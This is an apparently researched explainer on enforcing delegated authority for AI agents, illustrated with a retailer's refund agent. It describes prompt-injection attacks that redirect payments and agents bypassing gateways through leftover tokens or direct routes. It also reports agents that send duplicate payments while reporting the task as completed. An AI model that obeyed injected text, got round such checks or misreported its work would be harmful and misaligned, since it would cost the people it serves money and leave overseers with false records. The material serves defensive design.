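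When the system could not refuse unsupported arguments, attacks succeeded in 2.5 and 2.7 percent of cases with GPT-4o mini, because an attack can keep the user's goal and change only the recipient. Removing the record of earlier steps did not make attacks succeed more often, but it reduced task completion under attack by 10 and 13 percentage points. Agents therefore need some way to use what they have read, and a check that treats all of it as untrusted will block a lot of legitimate work.

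SARA's rules depend on a model's judgments, which the researchers acknowledge can be wrong, so the theorem about deterministic gates does not apply to SARA. Its full review starts only after the system detects text urging an action. If the system misses that text, or if the agent confuses euros with cents with no attacker involved, the call takes the ordinary path without full review.

A fixed rule can make a similar distinction, though less precisely. In a banking test, NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, whereas attacks succeeded 46.5 percent of the time without protection. In eight runs, however, the agent sent the injected payment to a known recipient, which the rule allows.

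The rule also refused a legitimate request to pay a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A user who says "pay this bill" has arguably let the bill determine the recipient. SARA could have the same difficulty, since a bill contains a request for payment to a stated account. Neither method can determine from the account number alone whether using it falls within what the user delegated.

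### Fixed rules at their best and worst

Fixed rules work best when a company already has a written policy that its tools do not enforce. In a simulation of airline customer service, 66.3 percent of the agent's calls that changed something violated the policy. With NOMOS's rules, 2.6 percent did. In a retail simulation, the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed at least as many tasks as it did without the rules. The rules take microseconds to evaluate and do not require a model during the task.

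*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that rules that read the current database before allowing a change helped when tools would carry out any well-formed call, but added little when the tools already enforced their own conditions. If the retailer's payment service already enforced Dana's limit, a separate rule for that limit would be mostly redundant.

The worst errors come from the rules themselves. The model that drafted rules for NOMOS turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the lookup tools needed for authentication. Automated checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent for the retailer. During development, one rule that looked sound would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it covered in successful runs. Yu and colleagues found this problem by replaying old transcripts, a test the retailer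 could run on its own past refunds.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic check can still be wrong. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), papers on enforcement generally assume that the policy is right and test only whether the system enforces it. A score of zero successful attacks in such a test therefore doesn't show that the policy is right.

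Some instructions are hard to express as rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. A permission pattern can block a command or a file path, but "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. The study estimates that the built-in controls cover about 7 percent of instructions on authorization and approval, and its method tends to overestimate coverage.

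### Model judges at their best and worst

A model judge can read an instruction that nobody has turned into a rule. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether judges based their decisions on the permission or only on the type of action. It paired identical operations with different evidence, such as a refund under an active delegation and the same refund after someone had revoked the delegation. Two of eight judges decided all 160 test cases correctly, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

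Another test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines. The engines supplied the correct answers, so a judge could at best match their rules. The best judge, Qwen3.5-27B, made 11 mistakes. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

A low number of bad approvals can also be misleading. When asked for a structured explanation, Qwen3.5-9B gave at least 117 unusable answers out of 160 in each run. The system blocked those calls, so it allowed at most two forbidden operations but completed no more than 13 of 80 legitimate ones. Requiring a fixed output format made every answer usable and raised the number of legitimate operations completed to 68 or 69.

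Authority is harder to judge when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code missed 17 percent of known cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 tool calls from the company's employees. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the reviewer in spring 2026 with requests that deliberately left the target or extent of a change unclear. It missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized actions it examined and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized ones. It did not examine edits to project files, which made up more than a third of all changes. Counting those edits, 81 percent of the unauthorized actions got through. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on one set of synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

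Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results so that neither can lead the reviewer to a bad decision. This causes part of the difficulty, because the reviewer can't determine whether "job abc123" is the job the user meant.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, used requests from the same benchmark to test whether a judge does better when it is also given the agent's stated goal and a quotation from the user. Unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 2 in 96 runs, but unfinished tasks rose from 76 to 87. After the team clarified the benchmark's terms, 40 to 49 percent of the runs that changed anything still changed a wrong target, depending on the design. None of the judges could inspect the environment to find out which object the user meant.

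Model judges can also be too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judge reported policy violations in 77 percent of 207 instances, while people found them in 20 percent.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that judging intent differs in kind from checking a rule. A company can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed within its limit, but it cannot observe what the user had in mind, so any verdict on intent is an estimate. This uncertainty matters less for delegated authority, which depends on what Dana asked for and was entitled to decide. When her words leave a real choice open, such as which of Ms Weber's two orders she meant, the check can return "ask".

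### Combining rules with a judge

A company can apply fixed rules first, then use a model as a judge to review any action the rules did not block. *AgentTrust* (2026) measured this combination on two test sets. On the independent one, the judge reduced missed dangerous actions from 6.4 to 0.3 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 2.1 to 4.8 percent. The tests in the table used different tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the systems.

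| Check and test | Bad actions allowed | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, written policies (Jing and colleagues) | 1 of 448 | 10 of 767 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, employees' use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Rules alone (*AgentTrust*) | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Rules and a judge (*AgentTrust*) | 0.3% | 4.8% |

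Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how rare bad actions are. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, 10 of them unauthorized, and the AgentTrust rates apply. Adding the judge would stop about 0.6 more bad refunds a day and wrongly refuse about 27 more good ones. The judge is worth adding only if a bad refund costs at least 44 times as much as a wrongful refusal, which is probably true for payments of 8,000 euros but may not be for refunds of 80 euros.

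Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. When Jing and colleagues placed another judge after Qwen3.5-27B, the added judge removed the one wrong approval but rejected another 171 legitimate requests.

Ordinary code can compare every relevant value for Dana's refund, so a judge would add little. A judge is more useful for Ms Weber's complaint. Fixed rules can restrict the agent to her orders and a total of 50 euros, while the judge considers whether a refund is appropriate. *ToolGuardian* had encouraging results when its model received structured facts and explicit policy guidance instead of raw code. The retailer's judge could likewise receive the delivery date and earlier refunds directly from company systems. It could then refuse the refund or refer the decision to Dana, but could not raise the 50 euro limit.

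## Where the authority check is placed

A check that decides every refund correctly does not protect the retailer if some refunds reach the payment service without passing through it. Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a *reference monitor*. This component compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

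- It must be tamper proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the check would not have solved the problem, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. The retailer's tool server similarly acts for the agent with its own token for the payment service, and a check on the agent's side cannot control what the server does next.

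*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls it the core of access control today. Another is to keep the design small and simple, because people do not notice an unwanted path in normal use. For example, the retailer's staff could use the refund agent for a year without learning of a second path to the payment service.

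### Five places for one check

The retailer could put its check in any of five places. The table assumes that it has written the 200-euro limit and the rule about the original payment method into each. The fourth column covers the additional case of a 180-euro refund to the customer's card when Dana asked for 80.

| Place | What it can compare | 8,000 euros to a stranger's account | 180 euros to the customer's card | Way round it |
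|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Dana's message and everything else the model reads | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Persuasive text or a misreading |
| Middleware in the agent program | The call and Dana's message | Refuses | Refuses | A call from any other program |
| Gateway | The call and the token | Refuses | Allows, unless it also receives the grant | A direct route with a valid token |
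| Authorization server | The request for a token | With `refunds:write`, never receives it | With `refunds:write`, never receives it | A token it has already issued |
| Payment service | The call, the token, the original payment and earlier refunds | Refuses | Allows, unless it also receives the grant | Another system that can pay out money |

The authority check can be written into the agent's standing instructions. Adding a rule such as "never refund more than the employee asked for" takes a minute, and the model has more of the context than a gateway or the payment service. But injected text can override the rule, and nobody can test a language model completely. Surapani and colleagues add that a prompt leaves no record of a policy decision. They also cite research in which agents learned to satisfy a measured objective while defeating its purpose, and conclude that the boundary belongs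 outside the component that training optimizes. They still value training a model to resist injected text, because it reduces the number of bad calls that reach the check outside the model.

**Middleware in the agent program** is ordinary code that runs after the model proposes a call and before the program sends it. It can compare 8,000 with 80 directly, because the agent program has both the call and Dana's message. Each agent's developers have to add and maintain it, and it does not cover calls from a second agent or a command-line program. Because it runs on the same machine as the agent, a coding agent with permission to edit files there might be able to change the check.

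**A gateway or proxy.** A gateway is a separate program that the agents' calls pass through, so one team can write rules for all the agents. Someone has to specify which argument of each tool is the amount and which is the recipient. The gateway usually does not receive the conversation. If it sits in front of the tool server, it also cannot detect when a tool does something other than what its name suggests.

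Once the **authorization server** has issued a token with `refunds:write`, it takes no part in the refunds that follow. Even a token for one refund or for a mission needs a later server to enforce its limits. The team that runs the company's logins and the developers of each business system split the work.

The check can be placed in **the target system**, which here is the payment service. A check there covers every refund the service makes, whether an agent, a script or a thief asked for it. The service also has the record of what the customer paid, but it usually doesn't have Dana's request. Its developers must build the check, and if an outside company runs the service, the retailer may have to accept whatever limits that company offers.

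### How one denial changes with the place

Surapani and colleagues work through the same question with a calendar assistant. They compare six places for the authority check, including three kinds of guard in or near the agent program and the *sandbox*, which restricts the files, network connections and processes an agent can use. They do not include instructions or the authorization server.

In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and the system records a grant that covers only reading that week's calendar. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The system labels the invitation's text as untrusted. The assistant then proposes two calls, one to look up the salary and one to send the email. The check refuses both because they fall outside the grant and because untrusted text prompted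 them. It records the decision, and the user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

The same email fares differently elsewhere:

- A guard next to the model has the recipient's address and can block the call, but it needs another component to tell it that the address came from the invitation.
- A wrapper around the email tool can forbid outside recipients. It cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted to send.
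- A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through.
- A guard over the whole workflow has the history and can refuse for the right reason.
- Only a check at the email service can stop a call that avoids the agent program altogether.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that moving the authority check from the model toward the resource gives it more power to stop a call but less context. They based this on reasoning and did not test it experimentally.

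The gateway's dilemma depends on what the token carries, as they acknowledge. If the token carried the user's grant, the gateway could refuse the email without knowing where the address came from, because permission to read a calendar does not cover sending mail. It would need the history only if the user had allowed some outside emails but not this one. A check can use such context if trusted software sends it.

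### Custody of credentials

A gateway governs only the calls that pass through it. The retailer's agent program already holds a token that the tool server accepts. Suppose the retailer puts a gateway between the two but leaves that token and the old network route in place. The agent program normally calls the gateway, which refuses the 8,000 euro refund. An agent that can also run commands could send the same refund straight to the tool server, which would accept it. The gateway's log would show only the refusal, so someone reading it might conclude that the rules were working.

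The retailer therefore has to decide which component has *custody* of each credential. It could issue the agent only tokens addressed to the gateway and let only the gateway hold the token for the tool server. The gateway would add that token to a call after the check had allowed the call. If the agent sent a refund directly to the tool server, the server would reject it because it carried the wrong token. A sandbox can add a second barrier by closing the direct network route. The retailer needs both barriers, because an agent may find a forgotten token, as the agent at PocketOS did, or a general-purpose tool may give it another route.

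Under the Model Context Protocol, local tool servers take their credentials from their environment, which makes it harder to keep those credentials from the agent. On a developer's machine, a coding agent that can run commands may be able to read the same environment and call the business system directly.

Moving credentials to a gateway also concentrates them. The intruders who broke into Salesloft found tokens for hundreds of customers' systems there. A gateway with permanent tokens for every business system would be a similarly valuable target.

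Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a design for controlling agents' actions, turns the need to cover every path into a condition on the whole system:

```text
for every interface e that can cause an outside effect:
    e runs if and only if Eval(A, P, S) = PERMIT
```

A is the proposed action in a standard form, P is the policy, and S is the current state, such as budgets and approvals. `Eval` can also return DENY, or DEFER when the action must wait for something such as a person's approval. The standard form is needed because agents can phrase the same action in many ways. Faramesh converts equivalent proposals into identical records and hashes them. A permit is valid only for the hash of the action it was issued for, so a permit for an 80 euro refund cannot be used for a refund of 8,000 euros.

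Fatmi describes two ways to enforce the condition. The system that carries out the action can reject any request without a matching permit, which would require changing the retailer's payment service. Alternatively, the control software can issue a narrow credential only after `Eval` returns PERMIT. This avoids leaving permanent broad tokens in the gateway, and it works with an unmodified payment service as long as the agent cannot obtain another credential that the service accepts.

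The condition also depends on a complete list of interfaces. For the refund agent, the list would include `create_refund`, the payment service's own API, any tool that runs commands and, if the agent has a browser, the website where staff issue refunds. Fatmi assumes that the check covers every path but gives no method for finding them.

In tests on one workstation, Fatmi tried 10,000 times to call a tool directly, 10,000 times through different client software and 10,000 times with an old permit attached to a new action, and every attempt failed. Fatmi had built the test tool to demand permits, so the results confirm that the permit check works but do not show that existing business systems would refuse such calls. Anderson had warned that unsuccessful break-in attempts give no basis for calling a system secure.

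Fatmi's *coverage* figures fit poorly with these results. Coverage is 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. It was 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. Taken literally, 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit in the first case and 7 in the second. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to test probes, injected faults and malformed requests, so the measurement may have counted attempts that the tool rejected.

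### A design that checks where the action happens

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) assigns the check to the component that carries out the action. Drawing on 11 sources, it divides a company's agent system into ten areas of responsibility and sets rules for the boundaries between them. Under one rule, the component that runs the agent may request an action, but a different component authorizes and performs it. Under another, the system's entry point establishes who is asking and with what authority, while each component that owns a protected resource enforces the rules for that resource. If an agent has delegated or postponed an action, the component that owns the resource authorizes it again when the action is carried out.

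These are divisions of responsibility, so components on opposite sides of one may run on the same machine. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues state that the separation becomes an enforceable security boundary only if the components also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains. For example, a retailer could design its refund check as a separate component and still gain little security if the agent program could read that component's token.

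In an investment agent built to try the design, a model chooses the steps, but a separate service holds the fund's limits and checks each trade against them. The request cannot change those limits. When a trade broke the limits, the system held it. It refused an override from the portfolio manager and from the person who had submitted the trade, even when the submitter was entitled to approve overrides. It accepted an override from a compliance officer. The system also refused to run a computation for a user who had logged in properly but lacked the entitlement for it.

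These probes show that the chosen boundaries can hold. As the researchers acknowledge, they built the agent around those boundaries, so the results do not show that another arrangement would do worse. The agent was also a prototype with no connection to a trading system, and it recorded approved trades instead of executing them.

### AuthZEN as a common interface

A retailer that checks refunds in several places can keep the 200-euro rule in one policy decision point and have every enforcement point consult it, rather than writing the rule separately for each. This arrangement used to tie a company to particular products. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains that an enforcement point written for one policy engine, Open Policy Agent, could not use a decision point based on XACML.

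AuthZEN, a working group at the OpenID Foundation, produced the Authorization API to remove that dependence. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, an application, a gateway, a small internal service or a backend system can all act as the enforcement point. For the 8,000 euro refund, any of them could send this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "employee", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "name": "create_refund",
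    "properties": {
      "amount_eur": 8000,
      "destination": "other_account"
    }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4417" },
  "context": { "agent": "refund-agent", "grant": "refund-4417-80" }
}
```

The decision point can look up the grant, find that it covers 80 euros and return false. The `context` field follows an example in the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, where an employee's request for a customer record also identifies the agent and the support case. Trusted software, not the model, has to fill in the grant.

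The standard specifies the format of the request but does not ensure that it contains the facts needed for the decision. A developer's blog post, *mastering secure apis and ai agents with zero trust*, describes an API gateway configured to send the decision point the web address, the HTTP method and some details of the user's login. If the retailer used that configuration for refunds, the decision point would receive the same request for a refund of 80 euros as for one of 8,000 euros.

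COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", addresses this for agent tools. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) defines how to map a tool's arguments to the fields of an AuthZEN request, so that a gateway or tool server can check them before the tool runs. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* notes that the enforcement point returns a refusal as a protocol error, which the client cannot ignore. Cerbos sells authorization software, and Olivier is one of its founders. The mapping is part of the tool's own definition, so if a developer leaves out the amount, the check again cannot take it into account.

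The Authorization API is finished. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The additions that matter most for agents are less settled. In November 2026, OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* still listed four of them as drafts:

- a general COAZ framework for any protocol
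- the COAZ binding for the Model Context Protocol
- the profile for requesting approval after a refusal
- a profile for *obligations*, which are actions an enforcement point must perform if it is to honor a decision

A company can therefore already use a stable standard to connect its enforcement points to one decision point, but it may have to revise the parts specific to agents. No version of AuthZEN makes a payment service query the decision point, so the retailer still has to place an enforcement point on every path.

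### Target or gateway

Checking at the target, here the payment service, covers every path to a refund because they all end there. The retailer can limit refunds without finding each agent, script and forgotten token. The payment service can also use facts that an earlier check would have to fetch, such as the original payment and the refunds already made. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service shows that checking every call is practical. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon's access control system checks each call by an agent there to decide whether the agent's role may perform that action on that resource. But the role does not identify the person behind the request or the task, so checking every call this way still leaves delegated authority unchecked.

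A check at the target is hard to extend across many systems. A retailer whose agents use twelve business systems would need twelve checks, some of them in software it cannot change. Different teams would interpret the refund rules differently and update them at different times. Each system would also have only its own records. The payment service could add up card refunds, but it would have no record of store credit that another system had already issued for the same order.

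A central gateway avoids much of this. The retailer can write a rule once, apply it to old and outside systems without altering them, and add up refunds and store credit together. It can also stop a misbehaving agent in one place. But the retailer then depends heavily on one component. Under Fatmi's rules, a failure of the control software always leads to a refusal or a delay, so an outage would halt all the agents' consequential actions. Anderson's requirement that people can test the mechanism completely also becomes harder to meet as the gateway gains rules and connections for twelve systems.

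### Combining the places

Because these weaknesses differ, it makes sense to check authority in more than one place, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. At the retailer, middleware could compare each call with Dana's message, because the agent program has both. The gateway could hold the credentials, apply company rules and pass on the grant. The payment service could reject any refund that lacked the gateway's credential or exceeded what the customer had paid.

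The 8,000 euro refund would then have to pass three checks, but they would not be fully independent if all three relied on the same decision point. If someone entered Dana's limit there as 20,000 euros, every enforcement point would apply the wrong figure. A simple rule in the payment service itself, such as comparing the refund with the original payment, is therefore worth keeping because it works without the shared policy.

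An extra check probably adds little delay. On Fatmi's workstation, converting an action to the standard form, deciding on it and recording the decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Even at 9.61 milliseconds each, checks on 30 calls would add less than 0.3 seconds. However, the software ran as a local process, so these figures exclude the round trip to a separate gateway.

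Dividing a system into many components adds traffic besides authority checks. In the investment agent, answering one question about a portfolio's carbon intensity took a total of 27 requests and replies between components. This total reflects the whole division of work, including calls to the model. It includes no authority check against the fund's limits, because the question involved no trade. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues advise separating components physically only where they need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or release schedules.

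Upkeep may be a bigger burden than delay, but neither Fatmi nor Yu, Rabhi and colleagues measured it. The gateway needs a mapping for each new tool, and the retailer must test each change to a refund rule at every place that applies it. A retailer that cannot do everything at once could start with the systems where a mistake would do the most damage. For its own payment service, a limit at the target covers the most paths for the least work. For an outside service that offers only broad tokens, a gateway that keeps those tokens away from the agent may be the only check the retailer can add.

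## Changes between the decision and the action

An authority check compares a refund with Dana's request, her limit and the company's records as they stand at one moment. The payment happens later, and by then the comparison may be out of date. Suppose the check allows the 80 euro refund on order 4417 at 10:00 and the money leaves at 10:01. Several things could go wrong in that minute:

- The customer withdraws the complaint, and Dana cancels the ticket.
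- A manager moves Dana to another team, so the order is no longer hers.
- A faulty or compromised program changes the amount or the destination.
- The payment service's reply gets lost, and the agent sends the refund again.

The decision at 10:00 was correct in every case.

### When a checked fact changes

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* error occurs when a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The cancelled ticket is an example. Agents are prone to this error because a model may take seconds to read one tool's result and choose the next call.

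*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks from an existing set of agent tests. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed. These are tasks where an error could occur, not observed errors. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, later work found that ten open-source browser agents had the same weakness, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

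Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses on the agent's side. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 14 percent of the vulnerable plans. Merging two calls into one cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds, but another program can still change a record in that time.

To close the gap, the payment service has to check and pay in one database transaction. The database carries out all the steps of a transaction or none of them, and it can keep other programs from changing the same records in the meantime. For Dana's refund, the transaction might look like this:

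```text
begin transaction
    require: the grant is active and unused
    require: the ticket for order 4417 is open
    require: the request matches the grant exactly
    record the refund and mark the grant as used
commit
```

If Dana cancels the ticket before the transaction finishes, the transaction fails. If the transaction finishes first, her cancellation comes too late, and the system can notify her. This works only for records that the payment service controls. The staff directory that lists Dana's team is probably a separate system, so the service may have to rely on directory data that is a few seconds old.

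The retailer also has to decide which changes matter. A cancelled ticket should stop the refund. It is less clear whether Dana's move should, because she was entitled to approve the refund when she asked for it and the customer is still owed the money.

Real products have had such failures. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did.

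The paper proposes that the service making a change require a live grant, current facts and a match with the exact effect when the change becomes permanent. It also reports a test of whether models would hold back when given timely notice. Notice prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with GPT, Fable and Sonnet models but fewer with Qwen and Gemma, whereas a check by the service does not depend on how the model reacts.

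### When a request goes out twice

A *replay* is the reuse of a request or credential that has already had its effect. An attacker can replay a refund on purpose, and an honest agent can replay one by retrying after a timeout. The damage depends on whether the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order as closed is idempotent, but repeating an 80-euro payment sends the money twice.

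Checking whether the refund exists before sending it again can still lead to a duplicate. For example, the agent might send the refund at 10:00:00 and get no reply. At 10:00:30 it looks up the order, finds no refund and sends it again. The first request was only slow, and when it completes at 10:01:30, the customer has received 160 euros in total.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking before a retry cannot rule out duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request may stay in progress. Li also tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74 percent. In 90 percent of the runs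 that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check for duplicates.

Waiting before checking helps if delays are short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes avoided duplicates in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided them in only 84 percent.

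The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. When Li's services accepted keys for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. After a delayed request, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates arose because the first attempt had no key or the agent created a new one for the retry. Trusted software should therefore supply the key, as ScopeGate requires.

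How that software builds the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If refunds used this method, a retry that fell into the next interval would get a new key, and the service would pay again. Two separate refunds with the same details in one interval would share a key, and the service would count them as one. The identifier of Dana's grant is a better basis for the key because the grant allows exactly one refund.

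An idempotency key does not show that the first request was right. If a program changes 80 euros to 8,000 before the first attempt, the payment service pays 8,000 euros, and the key only prevents a retry from paying it again.

### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

A single-use grant creates a dilemma when a payment times out. If the retailer treats Dana's grant as used and the payment never happened, the customer gets nothing. If it issues a new grant and the payment was only delayed, the customer gets paid twice.

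*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) presents a design that deals with both this dilemma and changed facts. The user first approves a list of exact actions. Trusted software then runs each action the model proposes through three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What happens to Dana's refund | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| H1: observation | The software matches the proposal to her approval and checks the facts it depends on | The proposal belongs to one transaction, but nothing can pay yet |
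| H2: issue | It checks the facts again, uses up any confirmation the policy requires and reserves the one permitted refund | A single-use grant tied to the program that will present it |
| H3: claim | It checks again at the component that holds the payment credential | The grant is claimed and the refund is in progress |

After H3, that component sends only the request tied to the claim. If the decision depended on a record that can change at the payment service, the service must also confirm that the record is still the version used for the decision.

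If the reply gets lost, the refund stays reserved and the software queries the payment service for the final result. The software cancels the reservation or issues one replacement only after the service confirms that it made no payment and will reject the original request if it arrives late. If the service can't confirm both, the refund stays unresolved until someone settles the matter with the provider.

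The tests support the design under the conditions Tong and colleagues set. They altered one element at a time in 13 runs, and none led to an unauthorized action. All 210 trials in Stripe's test mode ended as they predicted. In 30 more trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment at the same time. The cancellation took effect first every time, so they did not observe a case in which the confirmation did. They also submitted 44 attacks directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions.

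However, AID-Guard also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. Without attacks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 tasks unprotected and 20 with AID-Guard, while Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25. In most of the added failures, the agent chose a permitted function but filled in arguments that differed from the approved ones. Tong and colleagues describe requiring an exact match as a stress test, not a recommended setting. In a second round of tests, a looser grant that could be used three times raised completion from 12 to 22 tasks for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. None of the 864 attacked runs in that round had an unsafe effect.

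Marking untrusted text in the prompt, a simpler defense than AID-Guard, also left DeepSeek with no unsafe effects in 144 attacked runs, and the model still completed 41 tasks. But only one attack had succeeded without any protection. When the researchers told Qwen to carry out the attacks, marking the text contained 15 of 44, while AID-Guard contained all 44.

The retailer would probably lose less from exact matching than these tests suggest, at least on Dana's refund, where it knows the order, amount and destination in advance. It would lose more on a task such as Ms Weber's complaint. AID-Guard also increased the median time for a normal request from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds in an unoptimized prototype.

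### Approval for one exact call

When a refund exceeds Dana's limit, the call that eventually runs can also differ from the one a manager approved. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with *call-scoped rulings*. If a proposed call fails a check, the software reports which requirement is missing. An authority then examines the complete call, including its arguments. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, and each has a written mandate that limits what it may approve.

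In one of the paper's examples, a support agent needs a manager's approval to call `refund_customer`. Suppose the manager approves 300 euros on order 4417, payable to the customer's card. Like a permit in Faramesh, the ruling is tied to a hash of that call, so it does not cover a refund of 3,000 euros. The software uses up the ruling in the same step that sends the call, so the agent cannot reuse it for a second refund of 300 euros. The approval also does not raise the limit for later calls.

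This protects against altered arguments but not against a cancelled ticket. The call at 11:00 is identical to the one the manager approved at 10:00, so the hash still matches. The retailer would need to check the ticket again or let rulings expire quickly. Lost replies are also a problem, because APPA's log counts only the successes that tools report. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that APPA needs idempotency keys, or a later comparison with what actually happened, to guarantee that an action takes effect only once.

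The researchers tested APPA with three models, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On 20 corporate workflows that they designed, each model completed 88 to 90 percent of its 200 runs. Permissive control versions completed 90 to 92.5 percent but let through 30 to 39.5 percent of attacks. The system also tracks where information came from, so these results don't measure the rulings alone. In a further test, the researchers removed the instructions on how to fix a blocked call, and one model's completion rate fell to 35 percent.

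### Authority that outlasts its purpose

Even a correct grant of authority can remain in force too long. Surapani and colleagues call this *authorization decay*, in which authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work progresses. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the problem but may expire before the task is finished.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the problem in coding agents. A system named Portico gives the agent temporary permission to use a file and withdraws that permission after a trusted event, such as a passing test that Portico itself has run. The model's claim that it has finished a step does not count as a trusted event, because a misled model could otherwise prolong or end a permission.

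The main comparison was between Portico and a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. When an agent then tried to reuse a permission that should have ended, Portico refused in all ten cases and the other version allowed it in all ten. In a separate scripted test of six cases, stale permissions led to forbidden writes in all six without withdrawal and in none with Portico. Because the tests made the agent try to reuse old permissions, they confirm that withdrawal works but don't measure how often agents misuse such permissions.

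When Santos-Grueiro ran additional models on copies of real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico's withdrawal of permissions and all 42 without it. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents did not ask for new ones.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, offer a way to measure leftover access. At each step t, they compare the permissions the agent has, A(t), with those it needs, P(t), and count the difference:

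```text
excess = sum over all steps t of |A(t) \ P(t)|
```

Suppose the refund agent reads the customer's messages, makes the refund and sends a confirmation email, and each step needs a different permission. If it has all three throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, it has 0, 1 and then 2 unneeded permissions, for a total of 3. If it has only the current step's permission, the total is 0.

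The researchers separately count permissions that the agent has finished using. In the refund example, this count is 3 for both of the first two arrangements. Delaying a permission therefore reduces the total but leaves just as much old access behind. Averages over 12 simulated workflows show the same pattern:

| Arrangement | Total excess | Excess after last use | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
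| Everything in the domain | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
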